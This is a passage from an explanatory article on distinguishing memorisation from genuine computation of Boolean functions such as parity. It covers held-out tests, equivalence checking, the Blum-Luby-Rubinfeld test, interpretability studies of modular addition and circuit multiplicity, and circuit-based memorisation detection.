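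A low score on the withheld region is easier to interpret if the experimenter also withholds a few random rows from outside it. In the seven-input example with 32 rows withheld as a region, the experimenter could train on 72 of the remaining 96 rows and test on the other 24. A network that does well on those 24 and badly on the region has learned a function that differs from the target mainly inside the region. A network that does badly on both has failed to generalise even outside the region.

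## What held-out accuracy leaves open about the algorithm

Even a perfect score on every row leaves open how a system computes its answers, because many different programs produce the same truth table. Consider three programs for seven-input parity. A stored table looks up each pattern's answer. A running XOR reads the inputs in order and reverses its current answer at every 1. A counter adds up the ones in three bits, going back to 0 after 7, and then checks whether the count is odd. They agree on all 128 rows, so no test on those rows can tell them apart. They differ in other ways:

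| Program | Memory | With an eighth input added | If one internal bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table | 128 bits | Has no matching row | One of the 128 answers changes |
| Running XOR | 1 bit | All 256 answers right | Every answer reverses |
| Counter | 3 bits | All 256 answers right | Lowest bit: every answer reverses. Other two bits: no answer changes |

With 20 inputs, the stored table needs about a million bits, while the running XOR still needs one. Small details of an algorithm can matter too. If the counter stuck at 7 instead of going back to 0, it would still get every seven-input case right but would get 11111111 wrong.

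The counter's lowest bit flips at every 1, so that bit is a running XOR. We could call the counter a different algorithm, or the same algorithm plus two bits that never affect the answer. Researchers who study trained networks run into the same difficulty.

### Checking every input

The most direct way to check whether a system computes the function is to run it on every input pattern. At a million patterns per second, this takes one second for 20 inputs, 18 minutes for 30 and about 13 days for 40. Ghoukasian and Kratsios tested their circuit-learning method on every pattern for 12 and 15 inputs, but on 131,072 random patterns for 20 or more. A full run shows whether the system gives the right output for every pattern, but not which algorithm it uses.

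Formal equivalence checking can sometimes verify larger tables without running every row. The engineer needs the system as a logic circuit and a second circuit known to be correct. They feed both circuits the same inputs, XOR the outputs, and use a logic solver to search for an input that makes the result 1, which means the outputs differ. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits match on all 2^n rows. The running time is hard to predict, because the known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

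Another way is to reduce both circuits to a standard diagram, which is the same for both if they compute the same function. For parity the diagram is small, with 13 decision points for seven inputs and 199 for 100 inputs. For large trained networks, Chatterjee and Mishchenko (2019), in *Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting*, call this reduction computationally prohibitive. Their networks for recognising handwritten digits became circuits of 35 to 52 million gates. They also had to round the networks' parameters to eight bits, so a proof about such a circuit would apply only to the rounded network.

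Like a full run, a proof of equivalence concerns only the map. A solver could prove the stored table equivalent to the running XOR.

### The Blum-Luby-Rubinfeld test

For parity there is a much cheaper check, which Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld published in 1993. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describes it as the unofficial beginning of property testing, the study of what a few values of a function reveal about the whole. The tester picks two random patterns x and y, XORs them place by place to get a third, and checks whether

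f(x) XOR f(y) = f(x XOR y).

For example, 0111 and 0010 both have parity 1, and their XOR, 0101, has parity 0, as the equation requires. The parity of any subset of the inputs always satisfies the equation, because a 1 in the same position in x and y disappears from x XOR y and also cancels on the left-hand side. O'Donnell notes that these parities are the only functions that satisfy it for every pair.

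A function that nearly always passes must be close to a parity. To see why, use the coding from the previous section, with +1 for 0 and −1 for 1, and write f as a weighted sum of products. The probability of passing is then

1/2 + (sum of the cubes of the weights)/2.

The squares of the weights add up to 1, so the sum of the cubes is at most the largest weight. If f disagrees with its nearest parity on a share d of the rows, the largest weight is 1 − 2d. The probability that f fails the test is therefore at least d. *Gowers Uniformity, Influence of Variables, and PCPs* credits this bound to a 1996 analysis by Bellare and colleagues.

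If a function f passes on 300 random pairs, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, so f agrees with some parity on at least about 99% of all rows. The test takes 900 runs of f regardless of the number of inputs. For fewer than ten inputs, running the whole table takes fewer runs.

Other functions fail quickly. Three-input majority has weights 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, whose cubes sum to 1/4, so it passes each pair 62.5% of the time and passes ten pairs in a row less than 1% of the time. A lookup table that memorised half the rows of a parity and guesses the rest is wrong on about a quarter of the table, so it passes eleven pairs in a row less than 5% of the time, but a table that memorised every row always passes.

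The test does not show which parity the function is close to. A network that always answers 0 also passes, because 0 is the parity of no inputs. The reverse of a parity fails every time, so an experimenter should also test the function with its answers reversed. To find out which inputs count, the experimenter can use what *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) calls self-correction. For any pattern x, the experimenter picks a random pattern r and computes f(x XOR r) XOR f(r). If f is wrong on 1% of rows, this gives the nearby parity's answer for x at least 98% of the time, even if f is wrong on x. The majority answer from three tries is wrong about 0.1% of the time. Doing this for each pattern with a single 1 shows which inputs are in the parity.

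If the experimenter knows the target, 300 correct answers on random rows give the same 1% limit as the Blum-Luby-Rubinfeld test with a third of the runs. The Blum-Luby-Rubinfeld test is useful when nobody has the right answers. A 1% limit still allows mismatches on more than ten million rows of a 30-input table. It also counts all rows equally, which may not suit a system whose inputs are mostly zeros in practice. *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* (2025) studies tests for such uneven inputs.

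### Networks with the same score and different insides

Denker and colleagues warned in 1987 that networks seldom learn the solutions people prefer, but for a long time few researchers could say what networks learned instead. The best-known attempts to find out concern modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues analysed small transformers that had learned modular addition and found that the networks represented each number as an angle and addition as a rotation. They confirmed this by removing the corresponding parts of the computation.

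*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that networks with perfect validation accuracy could use different methods to add numbers modulo 59. Both methods represent the numbers 0 to 58 as points spaced evenly around a circle. The "Clock" method adds the two numbers' angles, while the "Pizza" method takes the midpoint between their points. All pairs with the same sum modulo 59 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. If two points are almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and the line is hard to identify.

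Each network used several circles at once, with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues kept only three circles, a Clock network still scored 100% and a Pizza network 91.4%. With one circle, the Pizza network scored 32.8% and failed completely at particular differences between the two numbers, as expected from the midpoint method. Most networks fitted neither description, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles at all.

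In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that there were two algorithms. They studied whole groups of units instead of single ones and found that each group's activity formed the same disc in both kinds of network. The Clock network's output also depended on the difference between the two numbers, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza method. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise finds one abstract procedure in both kinds of network, despite low-level differences.

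The later work makes a good case that the networks have more in common than the two names suggest. But they still respond differently to damage despite sharing a disc, and the gap between 91.4% and 100% remains. As with the counter and the running XOR, the number of algorithms depends on how detailed the description is.

### How reliably researchers can read off a mechanism

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested the methods on networks small enough to search exhaustively. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, they found 85 parts that computed XOR on their own. There were on average 536 consistent ways to interpret the units in each part as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total.

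They also worked in the other direction, starting from a formula and looking for units that carry out its steps. To test a match, they copied a unit's value from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as expected from the formula. They tried two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to fit them to the network.

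Larger networks had more such explanations. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer, but the number stopped falling at about four gates. XOR has only four input patterns, so there are few inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail. That can't be the only reason there are so many explanations, because Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working parts in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

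Two 2026 studies of language models produced results that are hard to reconcile. Both used programs that search a network for a "circuit", a small set of connections that reproduces some behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but a circuit found with rare words also worked on common ones, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check on their method, they also trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the method detected the difference.

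Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, instead kept the model and task fixed and varied the search settings, using only settings from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale turned each circuit into a standard statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many parts it involves. The statements for two randomly chosen circuits differed 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. These circuits were not interchangeable in function either.

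The studies varied different things, so both may be right. Changing the words may leave the mechanism unchanged, while changing the search settings produces circuits that perform different functions. Mahale's result covers one model and one task, and one of the four scoring methods supplied about half of the surviving circuits. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the search does find some real structure.

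One extracted circuit is still weak evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm, but researchers are working on stronger guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits with provable properties, because most current methods are heuristic. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when the examples used to find it change slightly.

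### Learning the circuit first

Ghoukasian and Kratsios avoid the problem by learning a circuit and then building the network from it. Their method, MACCHIATO, first estimates each input's influence from pairs of training rows that differ only in that input. It keeps at most K of the most influential inputs and groups the training rows by their values on those inputs. The majority answer in each group becomes a row of a small truth table, which Espresso turns into a short formula. The method then repeats these steps on the remaining errors and XORs each new formula into the old one, which reverses exactly the answers that the new formula marks as wrong.

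Because the conversion is exact, the claim about the algorithm holds by construction. Even here the description depends on the level. The network's XOR part adds up its inputs to get a sum s, and for four inputs it computes

s − 2(s − 1) + 2(s − 2) − 2(s − 3),

replacing any bracket or final result below zero with zero. This gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 as s goes from 0 to 4. The circuit diagram shows an XOR gate, but the network implements it by counting ones. If someone changed the sum to 5, which four inputs can't produce, the part would output 0 although 5 is odd.

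The error bound concerns whether the circuit is right about the target. With B inputs, T training examples, m stages and at most S relevant inputs at each stage, the share of wrong rows is, with high probability, at most

C × √( m × (2^S + S × ln(eB/S) + ln(m/δ)) / T ),

where C is an unspecified constant and δ is part of the allowed chance of failure. The bound requires that:

- the examples are independent, uniformly random rows;
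- the influence estimates are accurate, with a clear gap between the inputs the method should keep and the others;
- each stage uses fresh examples, whereas the practical version reuses them;
- the remaining errors at each stage depend only on the inputs chosen at that stage.

The last condition is stricter than it looks. Before the first stage the circuit always answers 0, so the "remaining errors" are the target function itself. The target can therefore have no more than K relevant inputs. Only one of the eleven experimental settings satisfies this, the one with 15 inputs, eight of them relevant, and K = 8. For that setting, with 20 stages, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the expression after C is about 2.3. Unless C is well below 1, the bound is useless there, although the actual error was only 0.7%. (Another version of the theorem allows targets that don't fit, at the cost of an extra error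 term.)

Ghoukasian and Kratsios compared their networks with conventionally trained ones of the same depth and width, on random functions of the relevant inputs:

| Inputs (relevant) | Training rows | K | Network built from circuit | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (8) | 1,000 | 6 | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| 12 (6) | 1,000 | 4 | 84.8% | 100.0% |
| 15 (8) | 4,000 | 6 | 83.8% | 100.0% |
| 20 (8) | 4,000 | 6 | 76.3% | 99.8% |
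| 23 (8) | 4,000 | 6 | 60.7% | 93.2% |
| 12 (8) | 500 | 6 | 79.8% | 72.1% |
| 15 (8) | 500 | 6 | 69.1% | 62.5% |
| 15 (8) | 1,000 | 8 | 99.3% | 72.7% |
| 20 (15) | 32,768 | 10 | 60.6% | 57.7% |
| 20 (8) | All 1,048,576 | 6 | 91.8% | 100.0% |
| 21 (10) | All 2,097,152 | 8 | 90.4% | 100.0% |

The method outperformed the trained network when data were scarce relative to the difficulty of the target, and by the widest margin when K was large enough to cover every relevant input. The network did better when it had enough examples. With 23 inputs and 4,000 rows, each input has on average only about one pair of training rows that differ in that input alone, so the method can barely identify which inputs matter. In the last two settings, the method got 8% to 10% of the rows wrong even though the training data included the whole table.

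The scores for the 12-input and 15-input functions cover the whole table, so they include the training rows. This makes little difference when 1,000 of 32,768 rows were used for training, but in the first two settings about a quarter of the test rows were also training rows.

The method would fail on parity of more than K inputs, even though it can use XOR gates. If it uses six inputs of seven-input parity, each pattern of those six appears in two rows of the full table, one with answer 1 and one with answer 0, so every vote is a tie.

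### Detecting memorisation without test rows

When the training data cover the whole truth table, no rows are left for a held-out test. Chatterjee and Mishchenko tried to detect memorisation from the system and its training data alone. A lookup table built as a logic circuit has an internal signal for each stored example that is 1 for that example and 0 for all others. So they run the training examples through a circuit, mark every signal value that occurs at most a set number of times, and run the examples again with those rare values flipped. With the values flipped, a lookup table no longer matches its stored examples, and its accuracy falls to chance.

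They tried this on three networks trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, flipping values that occurred at most 64 times.

| Network | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new images | Drop after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained briefly | 97% | 97% | 1.4 points |
| Trained for longer | 99.9% | 98.2% | 20 points |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 91.3% | 9.7% | 45 points |

The size of the drop ranked the networks correctly. But in the network trained on shuffled labels, about 90% of the examples produced no signal value that was unique to them. The network had memorised the labels without building the separate detector for each image that a lookup table would have.

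The check can mistake a correct circuit for a memoriser because its result depends on how the circuit is built. For example, a function that copies the first of its three inputs can be built as a plain wire, which has no rare values on the full table. It can also be built as an OR of four ANDs, each of which is 1 on exactly one row. Flipping those rare values makes the circuit output 0 on every row, so the check flags it.

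The method can also miss memorisation. A parity table can be stored as a decision tree that checks one input at a time. Every signal in the tree's upper levels is 1 on half the rows and 0 on the rest, so the method has no rare signals to flip. It also fails as a way to compare different kinds of system. A random forest that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy more slowly than the briefly trained network, which generalised well. Chatterjee and Mishchenko conclude that the method does not work against someone who wants to hide a lookup table.

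### Whether the internal rule matters

One view is that learning a Boolean function means only producing the right output for every input, because the function is nothing more than its truth table. The results of Méloux and colleagues make this view more appealing, because if thousands of incompatible explanations pass the same tests, it is unclear what "the" internal rule would be. They point out that an explanation may only need to predict a system and help control it, and that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different entities but make the same predictions.

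A stored table is right on every row without having worked anything out. We can expose such a table without looking inside the system by retraining it with some rows withheld and testing it on those rows. This is still a test of behaviour, but it covers several training runs instead of one finished system.

The internal rule matters more when the tests cannot cover every situation the system will meet. The counter that goes back to 0 and the one that sticks at 7 work equally well for seven inputs, but anyone planning to use eight needs to know which they have. Internal evidence can also show progress that scores do not reflect. Nanda and colleagues found that the mechanism for modular addition grew gradually during training, before the network removed the parts that memorised. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses their work as an example of how looking inside a network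 can reveal how it learns.

For a small table that covers every input the system will ever receive, the behavioural view seems right. For other systems, a claim about the algorithm is worth making if it predicts something that the known outputs leave open. For example, if a network keeps a running XOR, reversing one internal value should reverse every answer, and a researcher can test this. If only one answer changes, the network is behaving like a stored table. Even if every answer reverses, the result fits a counter equally well. Current methods for studying a network's internals can't replace a test on new inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still finds a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing what a system will do.
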